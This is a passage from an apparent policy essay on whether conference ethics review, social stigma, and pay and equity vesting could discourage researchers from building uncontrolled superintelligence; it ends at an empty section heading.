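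Checklists seem to have even less effect. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the checklists for 3,214 papers accepted in 2025 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. They found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. When authors in the main track answered "no" to a question, nearly half of their explanations were very brief, empty or otherwise inadequate, and 6% of all checklists contained contradictions. Many papers on language processing probably do carry little risk, so not all of the 53% were careless, but authors who leave the explanation blank are clearly not reflecting much. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) blames the format, arguing that a long checklist leads researchers to think of ethics as bureaucracy.

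### Stanford makes funding depend on review

By the time reviewers see a paper, its authors have usually finished the work. Stanford University built a process that starts earlier and gives researchers a stronger reason to cooperate. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues describe this process, the Ethics and Society Review, in *ESR* (2021). They designed it to cover a gap in the existing rules. American universities have boards that protect people who take part in experiments, but under federal guidance those boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Public funders ask applicants about the wider impact of their research, but Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues observe in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) that the funders' forms stress public benefit, so applicants have little incentive to mention harm.

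Researchers who apply for funding from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI have to submit a statement with their proposal that sets out the risks to society, to particular groups and to the world, and explains how the project's design will reduce them. After the institute picks the proposals it wants to fund, at least two professors from different fields read each one. They can approve it or ask the researchers to respond, and the institute doesn't release the money until the review is finished.

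One team wanted to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether software that learned to keep students enrolled would focus on those least likely to drop out. The team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them on diverse groups of students. Another team conceded that authoritarian governments might use its remote sensing models for surveillance, but argued that these governments could already collect the data to train their own. The panel pointed out that this argument relied on an assumption, but did not require an answer.

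In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, asked 16 teams to respond and eventually supported them all. Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their design. All were willing to go through it again. The answers were self-reported, and a few respondents had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, so the true effect may be smaller. The 58% is still much higher than the 17% of authors who changed their work after a flag at ICLR, though the two figures measure different things.

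Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and still lists the review panel's recommendations among its selection criteria. Training a leading AI model costs thousands of times as much, and no frontier lab needs Stanford's money. A lab could copy the design by withholding computing power from a training run until reviewers approved it. But its reviewers would have little power if they worked for the company and the chief executive could overrule them, as with the safety advisers at OpenAI. Stanford's institute also kept the final decision.

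### What reviewers look for

Under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, researchers should consider whether their technology could foreseeably "harm, injure or kill people", including through side effects. A reviewer who thought a paper brought uncontrolled superintelligence closer could flag it on that basis. But the code does not mention loss of control, and the reviewer would have to show that the danger was a foreseeable result of that particular paper.

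Such a flag would be harder to defend at ICML. ICML's *Research Ethics* tells authors that they need not fully address the risks of general-purpose methods "being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". Many researchers would put superintelligence in that category. The exemption is reasonable for a slightly better way to multiply matrices, but it also covers most of the research that makes AI more powerful.

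ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, which cover research on language, define a substantial ethical issue as a risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. Under that definition, reviewers can enforce a norm against building uncontrolled superintelligence only after researchers have adopted it.

Reviewing papers one at a time is also badly suited to a danger that grows gradually. Suppose a hundred papers each cut the computing power needed to train a given model by 5%. None would alarm a reviewer. But if the savings compound, training the model takes only 0.95¹⁰⁰ of the original computing power, or about 0.6%, and a lab could train something far more capable on the chips it already owns. The harm builds up as it does in Jonathan Glover's example of bandits who each steal one bean from every bowl. Efficiency was the most common type of impact in the statements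 that Nanayakkara and colleagues read, at 30%, and authors generally presented it as a benefit.

A conference could instead refuse papers from a whole line of research, but many researchers would resist. The Computational Complexity post accepted that there could be good reasons to reject papers for professional misconduct or biased data, but saw only "a fine line" between that and rejecting them because reviewers dislike their results or subject. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) says the ethics chairs wanted norms that would guide and educate authors rather than penalise them for technically important work. Jack Ruina had made a similar objection to the Star Wars boycott.

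NeurIPS already bars one kind of research because of its purpose, since its code prohibits work "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". Conferences can also impose harsh penalties for conduct that researchers agree is wrong. NeurIPS can reject all papers by authors who secretly arrange favourable reviews, and ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* says the conference collects the names of people who break its reviewing rules and may share them with other conferences and journals. So organisers can punish people, but they do so mostly for cheating.

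A similar ban on research whose primary goal is uncontrolled superintelligence would probably apply to almost nobody. Hardly any author would describe a paper that way, and most would sincerely say they were trying to make training cheaper or models more useful.

### Research that labs do not publish

Even a strict conference could judge only what researchers submit, and frontier labs leave much of their most important work unpublished. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail at NeurIPS in 2020. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, the hardware and the training method, citing competition and safety. A lab gains nothing commercially by explaining a new method to rivals, and it can use the method in its next model without a reviewer's permission.

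Researchers can also reach readers without a conference. NeurIPS lets them post papers online before review, and the papers can stay online if NeurIPS rejects them. If conferences began to refuse work on more powerful AI, labs would probably publish less of it. That might slow their competitors a little, but it would leave outsiders knowing less about what the labs can do.

Conferences have more influence over academics and students than over the labs, but the labs recruit from both groups. A doctoral student who could not publish work on automated AI research might choose another subject. But the labs also have influence at conferences. In 2020, 13% of the papers at NeurIPS had an author from Google, and about a third had authors from both companies and universities. An organiser who proposed a ban on papers about automated AI research would need the support of many people who work with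 the labs or hope to.

### Whether rules change habits without rejections

Supporters of ethics review can argue that rejections are a poor measure of its success. In 2020 most papers included at least some discussion of their impact on society, even those on theory, whose authors could easily have opted out. In the survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, 16% of respondents had sought outside help with their statements. Jan Leike, who later resigned from OpenAI, helped write an unofficial guide for authors. Students who have to think about harm in every paper may come to see this as a normal part of research, and may later ask about harm when choosing a job.

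Luccioni and colleagues say that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus for their own reviews. This may overstate NeurIPS's influence, because Bernstein and colleagues date Microsoft's research ethics programme to 2013, seven years before the first impact statements. At Stanford, Bernstein and colleagues seem to have learned partly from the weaknesses of conference review, which they criticised for coming at the end of a project.

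The rules have probably worked best where they were most specific. In 2021 some authors were still using image datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The organisers searched the submissions for their names, and NeurIPS now lists these datasets and tells authors to use them only to audit or criticise them. An author can check the list in a minute, but it is much harder to tell whether a method brings superintelligence closer. People who answer vague questions every year may just learn which phrases satisfy reviewers.

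NeurIPS could still ask a more precise question, such as whether a paper makes it easier for AI systems to design more capable ones without human supervision. It could also add loss of control to the concerns that reviewers can flag, and publish the number of flags each year. Reviewers would flag few papers for this concern at first, since few researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. But if the share of papers flagged for it rose each year, researchers who were privately worried would learn that more of their colleagues were worried too.

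## How work becomes disreputable, and whether AI labs should be stigmatised

A job can become disreputable without any action by a licensing board or conference committee, if enough people think less of those who do it. Some people who fear that superintelligence could cause extinction want this to happen to those building it. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, one of the bluntest, wants the public to shame lab researchers personally. Studies of other disreputable jobs suggest that shame hurts most when it comes from people with power over a worker's career, and that workers are good at defending themselves against it. Shame could also make a lab more dangerous if it mainly drives out careful people.

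### What turns disapproval into stigma

In the 1963 book that began modern research on stigma, the sociologist Erving Goffman defined it as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting". *My Work Is Meaningless*, a study of stigma in high-prestige occupations, lists Goffman's three kinds, which attach to a person's body, character or tribe. Lab researchers could face stigma of character for seeming reckless, and something like tribal stigma for working for a particular company.

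Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, complained that later researchers had come to treat stigma as something inside the person instead of something other people do. They broke it into parts that have to occur together. Hana, the invented researcher who left to do pre-training at a rival lab, shows what each would mean in AI:

- **Labelling:** people pick out one difference and name it, so that Hana is no longer an engineer but a "superintelligence builder".
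- **Stereotyping:** they connect the label with bad qualities, and assume that she is greedy or reckless.
- **Separation:** they come to see her as a different kind of person from themselves.
- **Loss of status and discrimination:** her old department stops inviting her to speak, and a university turns her down for a job.
- **Power:** the people doing all this have enough influence for it to affect her life.

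Link and Phelan preferred the word "label" to "mark" because a label can be false, as it was for women called witches. They describe a 1987 experiment in which Link and colleagues asked people to react to a description of a person. Half read that the person was a former mental patient, and half that the person had once had back pain. People who believed that mental patients were dangerous tended to reject the former patient but not the person with back pain. Calling Hana a superintelligence builder will likewise hurt her only among people who think that building superintelligence is reckless, so critics still have to persuade people that it is dangerous.

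Link and Phelan use the example of patients in a psychiatric programme to show that stigma requires power. The patients might call some of the staff "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant, joke about them and avoid them. They would then have met every condition for stigma except power, and the staff would be no worse off. To judge whether one group can stigmatise another, Link and Phelan ask whether it can make the whole culture notice the label, accept the stereotype and keep the two groups apart, and whether it controls access to things like jobs, education and housing.

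Most critics of AI labs are in the patients' position. A protester can call an engineer a monster outside the office but does not decide who gets hired or promoted. In Silicon Valley, the people who do make such decisions seem to have used their influence against the critics, since Jasmine Sun found that "doomer" was about the lowest-status label there. University departments, prize committees and other employers could damage lab researchers' careers if they chose to stigmatise the work.

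### How people in tainted jobs keep their self-respect

Ashforth and Kreiner's *Contextualizing Dirty Work* discusses jobs that many people find repugnant for physical, social or moral reasons. Such jobs can still be prestigious, as those of defence lawyers and lobbyists are, though they would have more prestige without the taint. A "critical mass" of disapproving observers is enough to keep a stereotype alive, even if others don't disapprove.

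Research mostly finds that people in these jobs don't think badly of themselves. Ashforth and Kreiner argue in *How can you do it?* that this is because stigma encourages a strong culture among the people who share it, and that culture gives them reasons to be proud. Bouwmeester and Kok (2018), in *Moral or Dirty Leadership*, summarise the usual methods. Workers can reframe the job by stressing the good it does, recalibrate the standard by which others judge it, or refocus on the parts that nobody objects to. They can also condemn their critics or compare themselves with people who behave worse.

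All of these are easy to imagine at a frontier lab. A researcher might talk about curing diseases, judge the company by whether it is safer than its rivals instead of whether it is safe, or concentrate on making the current product more reliable. After the financial crisis, researchers found that retail bankers most often defended themselves by blaming other groups. The argument that a careful lab must race because its competitors are careless has the same form. The competitors may really be careless, so the argument could be true, but people under moral attack would find it attractive either way.

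Workers defend themselves most strongly when their work is seen as morally tainted. According to *Dirty work and dirtier work*, people tend to regard physically or socially dirty jobs as more necessary than evil, but morally dirty jobs as "more evil than necessary". Workers in morally dirty jobs respond by seeing themselves as a distinct group, relying more on one another and condemning their critics. Campaigners who shame a lab's staff may therefore make them more loyal to it.

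Stigma can change what organisations do. Bouwmeester and Kok describe how the Dutch bank ING proposed a 50% pay rise for its chief executive in March 2018, then withdrew it after a public outcry and the loss of many clients. They also interviewed 12 managers at consulting firms, an industry with a reputation for overworking junior staff, and one junior colleague of each. The managers made excuses, but their firms had also introduced coaching, regular reviews and time off after intense projects. Bouwmeester and Kok could not conclude that these measures were moral, because a firm can also use them to get more work out of people. Safety policies that a lab adopts under public pressure would raise the same doubt.

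People who have not yet joined an occupation lack the protection of its culture, so stigma may deter students more than it affects current staff. *When dirty work meets social identity*, a study of Chinese hospitality students, cites evidence that people who see their work as dirty are more likely to burn out and want to quit, and that this puts others off the career. But a student gives up much less by avoiding hotel work than by turning down a frontier lab, so the effect in AI could be much weaker.

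Jobs also become more or less reputable over time. Ashforth and Kreiner note that actors, shopkeepers and moneylenders were once considered morally suspect. American cosmetic surgeons and tattooists became more respectable by adopting professional training and standards, which a frontier lab could also try. Sudden events can change a job's reputation too, as when the recession of 2007 to 2009 did much to stigmatise investment bankers. A serious accident would probably change the reputation of AI researchers faster than any written argument.

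### How a norm spreads

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divide the life of a new norm into three stages. In the first, a few "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade others. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, for example, was so affected by the battle of Solferino in 1859 that he helped found what became the Red Cross, and campaigned for armies to spare medical staff and the wounded. In the second stage, once enough people accept the norm, it spreads quickly because others want to fit in, look legitimate and think well of themselves. In the third, people take it for granted and stop discussing it. Professions are particularly good at bringing norms to this last stage, because training teaches new members what to value as well as what to do.

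Finnemore and Sikkink found that norms among states rarely began to spread rapidly before about a third of states had adopted them. Many new norms never get that far. Campaigners for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to win over twenty countries, and then about 48 more followed in twenty years. The campaign against land mines was much faster, with the support of 60 states in May 1997 and 124 by that December.

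The norm against building uncontrolled superintelligence is still in its first stage, in which norm entrepreneurs such as Jacob Coxon and Geoffrey Hinton try to persuade others to adopt it. Support from a third of all AI researchers might not be enough for it to spread, because some researchers matter more than others. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if a norm can't achieve its purpose without that state's support. Britain and France were critical to the norm against land mines because they produced them. In AI, the critical people are the researchers who can run the largest training projects. If a third of machine learning professors refused to run such projects, most of them would be refusing work they couldn't do anyway.

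The comparison with land mines is also discouraging in one way, because the norm against mines did not have to be universal to help. The United States never joined the treaty, but the norm spread anyway, and people were spared wherever other armies stopped laying mines. A norm against building superintelligence could fail completely because of one lab, so nearly everyone capable of the work would have to accept it, or a government would have to restrain those who did not.

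### Blaming an act, a company or a person

Stigma can attach to an act, a company or a person. People can think it shameful to train a system nobody could stop and still respect someone who does so without yet understanding the danger. The Göttingen physicists renounced a kind of work without condemning anyone who did it. Stigma attached to a company also reaches its accountants and safety researchers, and stigma attached to a person can follow them into their next job.

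These differences affect people's incentives. Someone can escape the stigma on an act by stopping, and the stigma on a company by resigning, though a researcher who resigns might simply move to a lab with a better reputation. A researcher whom others will still consider evil after leaving has no reputational incentive to leave.

Blame for individuals also tends to depend on how much choice they had. Bouwmeester and Kok cite the view that people would judge the chief executive of a tobacco company more harshly than a manual worker there. By that standard, the heads of the labs deserve the most blame, followed by those who design training runs. A junior engineer whose visa depends on the job deserves much less.

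### Geoffrey Miller's case for stigma

Miller first made a prediction. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), an entry for an essay contest, he argued that public revulsion might delay artificial general intelligence beyond 2043, and took no position on whether this would be good. Job losses, sexual uses of AI and violent crimes would set it off. People would then start to see AI research as evil, which would deprive it of four things it needs:

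- **Talent:** friends, partners and relatives would shun AI researchers, who could easily find well-paid work in fields like cybersecurity or gaming.
- **Money:** investors would avoid AI companies, and also larger firms that owned one, such as Google.
- **Suppliers:** chip makers, cloud providers, banks and lawyers would refuse to deal with the labs for fear of sharing their reputation.
- **Legal tolerance:** governments would find it easier to agree on bans, as they did after the public had come to abhor chemical weapons and human cloning.

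Miller thought AI researchers would be easy to shame because they were used to being admired. He contrasted them with researchers in fields like behaviour genetics, who had faced hostility for decades and learned to withstand it. But research on tainted jobs suggests that stigma produces the defences he thought AI researchers lacked. He also thought anger about problems like deepfakes or unemployment could trigger the stigma, but that anger might punish companies that make chatbots and image generators without stopping anyone from building superintelligence.

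By 2025 Miller was advocating what he had predicted. In an online debate, he argued that people who say AI might kill everyone's children, but won't condemn those building it, look as if they don't believe their own warnings. He wanted the public to denounce everyone working towards superintelligence, including safety staff, whose work he considered mostly public relations. Those who left could regain acceptance by telling the public what they had seen and joining the opposition, which gives a shamed researcher a reason to leave.

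Critics doubted that moderate disapproval would be enough, and pointed out that pornography makes a lot of money despite its stigma. Miller answered that a few people with a camera can make pornography, whereas a leading AI model requires huge investment, scarce chips and many skilled staff, all of which outsiders could withhold. This is a good answer about suppliers and investors, but they also have the most to gain from AI.

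Miller cites his own field as an example of successful stigma. He believes political hostility has held back evolutionary psychology and behaviour genetics by keeping students, grants and journals away. Even if he is right, stigma may not work the same way on frontier labs, because those fields depended on universities and public funders, while the labs can pay for their own research and do not need to publish it.

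### The narrower version

Others in these debates wanted to stigmatise only the people directly responsible for frontier development. One of them objected that Miller's phrase "anyone associated with" building superintelligence would cover people trying to stop it, and that the stigma might spread to engineers working on self-driving cars. Miller largely agreed, and said he did not object to AI built for a specific purpose.

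The narrower version is easier to defend because it punishes people for something they can stop doing and leaves them other work in the same field. But it depends on the public making fine distinctions, and stigma usually spreads through crude ones. Link and Phelan note that people have to oversimplify a great deal to create a labelled group. Someone who despises OpenAI is unlikely to ask which team an employee works on.

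### Objections and replies

An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the people Miller wanted to shame, took part in the 2025 debate. Another participant had likened the careerism of many lab staff to that of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. The researcher, much of whose extended family had died in the Holocaust, found this abhorrent, and wrote that such attacks gave no reason to engage with the people making them and that radicals often delay the causes they support. The researcher also claimed to be working on alignment at OpenAI because the risk was serious, and to be willing to talk to people who disagreed.

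Research on moral taint would predict this reaction, since the researcher condemned the condemners. It is only one person's reaction, and nobody expects the targets of a campaign to praise it. Miller denied that his position was radical, because the heads of the major labs had acknowledged a significant risk of extinction. Another participant told the researcher that someone could reasonably believe lab staff were doing enormous harm without being unhinged. Both replies defend the belief, but neither shows that comparing people to Nazis would persuade any of them to resign. The comparison seems far more likely to have the opposite effect.

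Several participants worried that calling people evil ends conversations that might gradually change their minds. One suggested calling the researchers' work evil, but not the researchers themselves. Miller replied that a decade of friendly conversation had failed, because AI had become more powerful much faster than it had become safer. He has a point, since insiders have rarely, if ever, persuaded a lab not to train a model. But friendly relations have achieved something. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, whose warnings reached millions of people, were lab employees who agreed with many of the critics, and they might have been less willing to say so if those critics had called them traitors.

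Another objection was that stigma works only for a majority. Contempt can discourage people from eating meat where nearly everyone is vegetarian, but where few people are, calling meat-eaters murderers mostly damages the accuser's reputation. Miller answered that most of the public already worries about AI and only needs to realise that it is a majority. This may be true of the public, but few AI researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry, and an engineer whose colleagues admire the work can ignore the public's disapproval.

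A stigma on whole companies would also fall on safety staff. Miller accepts this because he thinks they help the labs look responsible, much as the American Medical Association thinks a doctor's presence helps an execution look responsible. Those who believe that safety staff reduce the danger will think stigmatising them does far too much harm. Safety staff are also the easiest people at a lab to shame, since they already agree that the work may be catastrophic.

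### If the most cautious fifth leave

Suppose a lab has 100 equally productive researchers, one at each caution score from 1 to 100, with an average score of 50.5. If stigma drives out the 20 most cautious, output falls by 20% and the average caution score falls to 40.5. If the lab then hires 20 people who are about as cautious as those who stayed, output recovers but the average caution score stays at about 40.5.

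To compare the two effects, suppose that each researcher adds danger equal to 100 minus their caution score. The lab starts with a total of 4,950. Losing the 20 most cautious people reduces this by only 190, or about 4%. Each replacement adds 59.5, so the lab becomes more dangerous than it was at the start once it has replaced four of the 20.

The result depends heavily on who leaves. The table shows the danger as a percentage of its starting level, assuming that any replacements are as cautious, on average, as the people who stayed.

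| Who leaves | Average caution of those who stay | Danger with no replacements | Danger if the lab replaces all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 most cautious | 40.5 | 96% | 120% |
| 20 people at random | 50.5 | 80% | 100% |
| The 20 least cautious | 60.5 | 64% | 80% |

If new workers replaced two-thirds of those who left, as in the earlier labour-market example, the lab would fill 13 of the 20 places left by its most cautious researchers, and the danger would rise by about 12%. If the 20 were senior researchers, who are much harder to replace, the lab would fill only about three of the places, and the danger would stay about the same. The scores are arbitrary, but the example shows that driving out cautious people helps only if the lab can replace very few of them.

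An average can also hide the most serious loss. If only people who score above 80 would insist on stopping a dangerous training run, the lab has gone from 20 such people to none.

Supporters of stigma can reply that it might drive out different people, because someone who joined a lab for the prestige should leave sooner when the prestige disappears than someone who joined to prevent a disaster. Stigma would then make the lab both slower and safer, as in the last row of the table. But for now, prestige-seekers mostly want to impress other people in the industry. Many of the best-known people to leave OpenAI, such as Jan Leike, were safety researchers. Miller's own account of behaviour genetics suggests that the people who stay in a stigmatised field are those who least mind what others think of them, which is an alarming trait in people building superintelligence.

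### The prestige of lab work in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, many kinds of people publicly opposed the labs' goal by signing the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The first signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (another pioneer of the field), Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several evangelical leaders. Few of them had any influence over a lab researcher's career. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell were exceptions, because researchers in the field care what they think.

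Of the people the Future of Life Institute quoted, most criticised the project or the companies, and none attacked ordinary researchers. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines "immoral". Russell said the statement was only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. Someone could agree with Russell and still respect a friend who worked at Anthropic.

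The institute released a national poll with the statement, in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, used this to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, because people can want regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing the race. The published results also concern policy, and do not show whether people would think less of someone for working at OpenAI.

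The industry's image got worse in 2026. In August, a Pew Research Center poll found that scepticism about AI had passed what *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* (Tangermann, 2026) called a symbolic threshold. Ten days later, *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman* (Tangermann, 2026) described OpenAI's chief executive as "public enemy number one". But the anger was growing along with opposition to data centres, and people can object to a data centre near their home without having any view on superintelligence. The anger was also directed at a famous executive with a great deal of control over what his company does, not at the thousands of people who work for him.

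In September 2025 a few protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, where employees had to walk past them. There is no sign that the strikes made either company a less desirable place to work.

The industry's leaders also continued to receive honours. TIME chose the "architects of AI", including Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, as its person of the year for 2025, although the magazine selects people for their influence, whether good or bad. Recruitment is better evidence of the labs' standing, and they are still competing fiercely for well-known scientists. A company whose reputation has begun to suffer can keep hiring by offering more money, but these labs still seem to be hiring people whom other employers want.

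People in the industry still seem to risk more by expressing concern than by ignoring it. A study covered by Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, found that 82% of AI workers keep quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they fear damaging their reputations. "AI workers" is a much broader group than researchers at frontier labs, and many lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" by name, but signing a letter that one's employer has endorsed is safer than contradicting a manager in a meeting. People who are afraid to raise safety concerns in front of colleagues are unlikely to shun those who have no such concerns.

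## Pay, equity and access to computing power

In November 2026 Anthropic listed on the stock market and made thousands of its employees rich, at least on paper. A researcher who refuses to help build superintelligence may have to give up a large part of that money and lose access to the computers needed for the most ambitious experiments. Economists have measured how much extra pay people want for doing work they consider wrong. The amounts are small compared with what frontier labs pay, but having money can also make it easier to refuse.

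### Why disreputable jobs might pay more

In 1776 Adam Smith attributed the high pay of opera singers and dancers partly to "the discredit of employing them in this manner". He expected that if the public stopped looking down on these jobs, more people would apply and the pay would fall. Economists use the term "compensating differential" for extra pay that makes up for an unpleasant feature of a job, such as stigma or danger.

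Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, use a simple model of this. A person accepts a job if

*w* − *c* − *θm* ≥ *u*

Here *w* is the wage, *c* is the cost of the effort, *m* is how immoral people think the job is, *θ* is how much this person minds, and *u* is the value of their best alternative. The lowest wage the person will accept is therefore *u* + *c* + *θm*. An employer who pays everyone the same wage has to pay enough for the most reluctant person it needs to hire to accept.

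Suppose a lab has become disreputable, and 100 engineers could work there. The first wants an extra $10,000 a year, the second $20,000, and so on up to $1 million for the last. The lab can hire 20 of them by paying a premium of $200,000 each, but needs $800,000 each to hire 80. In both cases it gets the people who mind least. If a campaign doubled the amount everyone wanted, the lab could still hire the same 20 people by paying twice the premium.

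### Evidence from graduates and Swiss workers

In a 1996 study of Cornell University graduates, the economist Robert Frank found higher pay in professions and firms that people considered less socially responsible. He also asked final-year Cornell students to choose between pairs of similar jobs with the same salary. Nearly nine in ten preferred writing advertisements for the American Cancer Society to writing them for Camel cigarettes. To switch, those students wanted about $24,000 more a year on average, with a median of $15,000. These were large sums for a new graduate in the 1990s, but the jobs were hypothetical.

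Schneider and colleagues looked for the same pattern across Switzerland. They asked 177 Swiss university students to rate how immoral various industries were, including tobacco, weapons and gambling, and compared the ratings with the pay of 32,638 workers between 2010 and 2016. After they adjusted for differences such as age, experience and managerial duties, hourly pay was 14.8% higher for each standard deviation increase in an industry's perceived immorality. When research assistants who did not know the study's purpose chose a different set of industries, the premium fell to 7.4% with students' ratings and 9.1% with ratings from a sample of the wider public.

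This is reasonable evidence that disreputable industries pay more, but they may do so for reasons other than stigma. Lending and weapons manufacturing could need scarcer skills, for instance, which the data would not fully capture.

### Who accepts immoral work in the laboratory

Schneider and colleagues created small labour markets with 240 participants to isolate the effect of immorality. Groups of six competed over 15 rounds for jobs advising a client, who had to pick one of ten options. Nine options earned the client one Swiss franc and added enough to a UNICEF donation to treat a child for malaria. The tenth earned the client nothing and took one treatment away. In some markets the job was to recommend a good option, while in the others the adviser had to recommend the harmful one and state in writing that it would save the most children. After every round, participants saw one another's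 photographs and who had taken the job.

Everyone had first played a game in which they could earn more by lying about a die roll, at the likely expense of another player and the charity. About 27% lied for gain at least once. When the work was honest, nearly everyone offered to do it, whether or not they had lied in the game, and the wage settled near 2.90 francs. When the work was dishonest, the average wage was about 2.60 francs higher, and the gap grew over time. The liars offered to do the dishonest work in 91% of the rounds and the others in 62%. More than a fifth of the others never offered, although they could have asked for up to 50 francs.

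A large premium attracted many people but not everyone. Markets for honest advice settled at six jobs a round, while those for dishonest advice stayed below four on average. However, the stakes were only a few francs for an afternoon, which is much easier to turn down than a career.

A second experiment bears on the argument that someone else will do the work anyway. The immoral job was to spread a false statement about gun deaths and move donations from a gun safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Each market had four such jobs, and computerised workers filled any that people refused, so refusing prevented nothing. Someone who took the job could even do some good by paying 0.2 francs to move 0.4 francs of the donation instead of 0.6. Anyone who cared only about results should have wanted the job. But the people who had behaved more honestly in the earlier game were reluctant to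 take it, and the wage premium persisted. Like Bernard Williams's chemist, George, they seem to have objected to doing the work themselves.

These results suggest that if lab work became disreputable, it would increasingly attract people who mind harm less. But Schneider and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that people hired for the immoral job were more likely to pay to reduce its harm than people hired for a comparable moral job were to pay to increase its benefit. The immoral job's higher wage may have made generosity more affordable, and the data gave some support to this explanation. Workers who are less scrupulous when they apply may therefore not always behave worse once hired.

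### What frontier labs pay

Few pay figures for individual researchers are public, and the largest come from anonymous reports of offers. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a few worth billions (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). Such offers went to a handful of people and usually depend on the recipient staying for years or on a share price. They are a poor guide to what an ordinary engineer earns, but they show how much a company will pay to avoid losing someone it considers irreplaceable.

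High pay did not always keep researchers from leaving. Axios reports that several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. In January 2026 three founding members of the start-up Thinking Machines also returned to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that people were leaving the start-up because of "insane packages". Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion but could not afford to pay many employees the six- and seven-figure cash sums that bigger companies offered.

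Anthropic's staff now cost more than $100,000 per person per month, according to Hale (2026) in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That is at least $1.2 million a year, but staff costs can include payroll taxes and the accounting value of shares, so the figure is not a reliable guide to a typical salary.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company completed its offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each the next day (Anthropic, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) counts about 1.77 billion shares that employees could buy through options and 1.03 billion that the company had promised them. At the offering price, these shares were worth $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

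That average is misleading because it ignores tax and the price employees must pay to exercise their options, and it includes shares they will get only if they stay. Early employees also hold far more than recent ones. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more, while *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the number at about 600. Someone who joined in the summer of 2026 presumably has a small fraction of that.

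Labs compete for a small number of people with highly paid skills, and would have to pay them well even if everybody admired the work, so pay this high is not evidence that people think the work is wrong. Labs may even be getting some people at a discount. Earlier research that Schneider and colleagues review found that people accept lower salaries for work they find meaningful, and that a firm attracted many more applicants when it advertised its work as socially oriented. A lab that tells recruits they will cure diseases or protect humanity benefits from the same effect, and stigma would have to cancel that discount before it could create a premium.

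### How vesting works

Companies spread out payments in shares to keep people from leaving. An employee at Anthropic may hold options, restricted stock units or ordinary shares, according to *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a guide from the wealth advisory firm Aspiriant. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share on a later date. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it is worth something only if the market price is higher.

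The usual process has four steps:

1. The company grants the employee a number of shares or options, often to be earned over about four years.
2. For an initial period, known as the cliff, the employee earns nothing. Anyone who leaves during it loses the whole grant.
3. At the end of the cliff, a first portion vests, meaning that the employee has earned it and can normally keep it after leaving. More vests each month or quarter.
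4. The employee sells the shares, if there is a buyer and the company's rules allow it.

Suppose Nora, the invented researcher who refused to work on a training run, had joined a listed lab with a grant of 48,000 restricted stock units, earned evenly over four years with a six-month cliff. Axios reported a six-month wait at Anthropic, where Jacob Coxon left after four months. The other numbers in Nora's example are invented. Her first 6,000 shares vest at six months, and 1,000 more vest each month after that. If she left one month before the cliff ended, she would receive no shares. If she left one month after, she would have 7,000, worth $630,000 at $90 a share.

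| | Leaves after 5 months | Leaves after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Shares she keeps | 0 | 7,000 |
| Their value before tax | $0 | $630,000 |
| Unvested shares she loses | 48,000 | 41,000 |
| Their value before tax | $4,320,000 | $3,690,000 |

By waiting two months, Nora would gain $630,000 on top of her salary. Leaving before the cliff would take strong convictions, and an employer who wanted to keep her quiet until then would hardly need to say anything. After the cliff, she gains another $180,000 every two months. She still leaves millions behind whenever she goes, and companies often make new grants before the old ones run out, so there may never be a convenient time to resign.

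The value of the grant can also change quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Nora's 7,000 shares would have lost $162,400. Kahn and Goldman report that Google and Meta have reduced this risk for some AI researchers by letting their shares vest faster, so the researchers can sell them within months. Faster vesting makes a job more attractive, but it also shortens the time for which the company can use the shares to retain someone.

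### When money makes refusal easier

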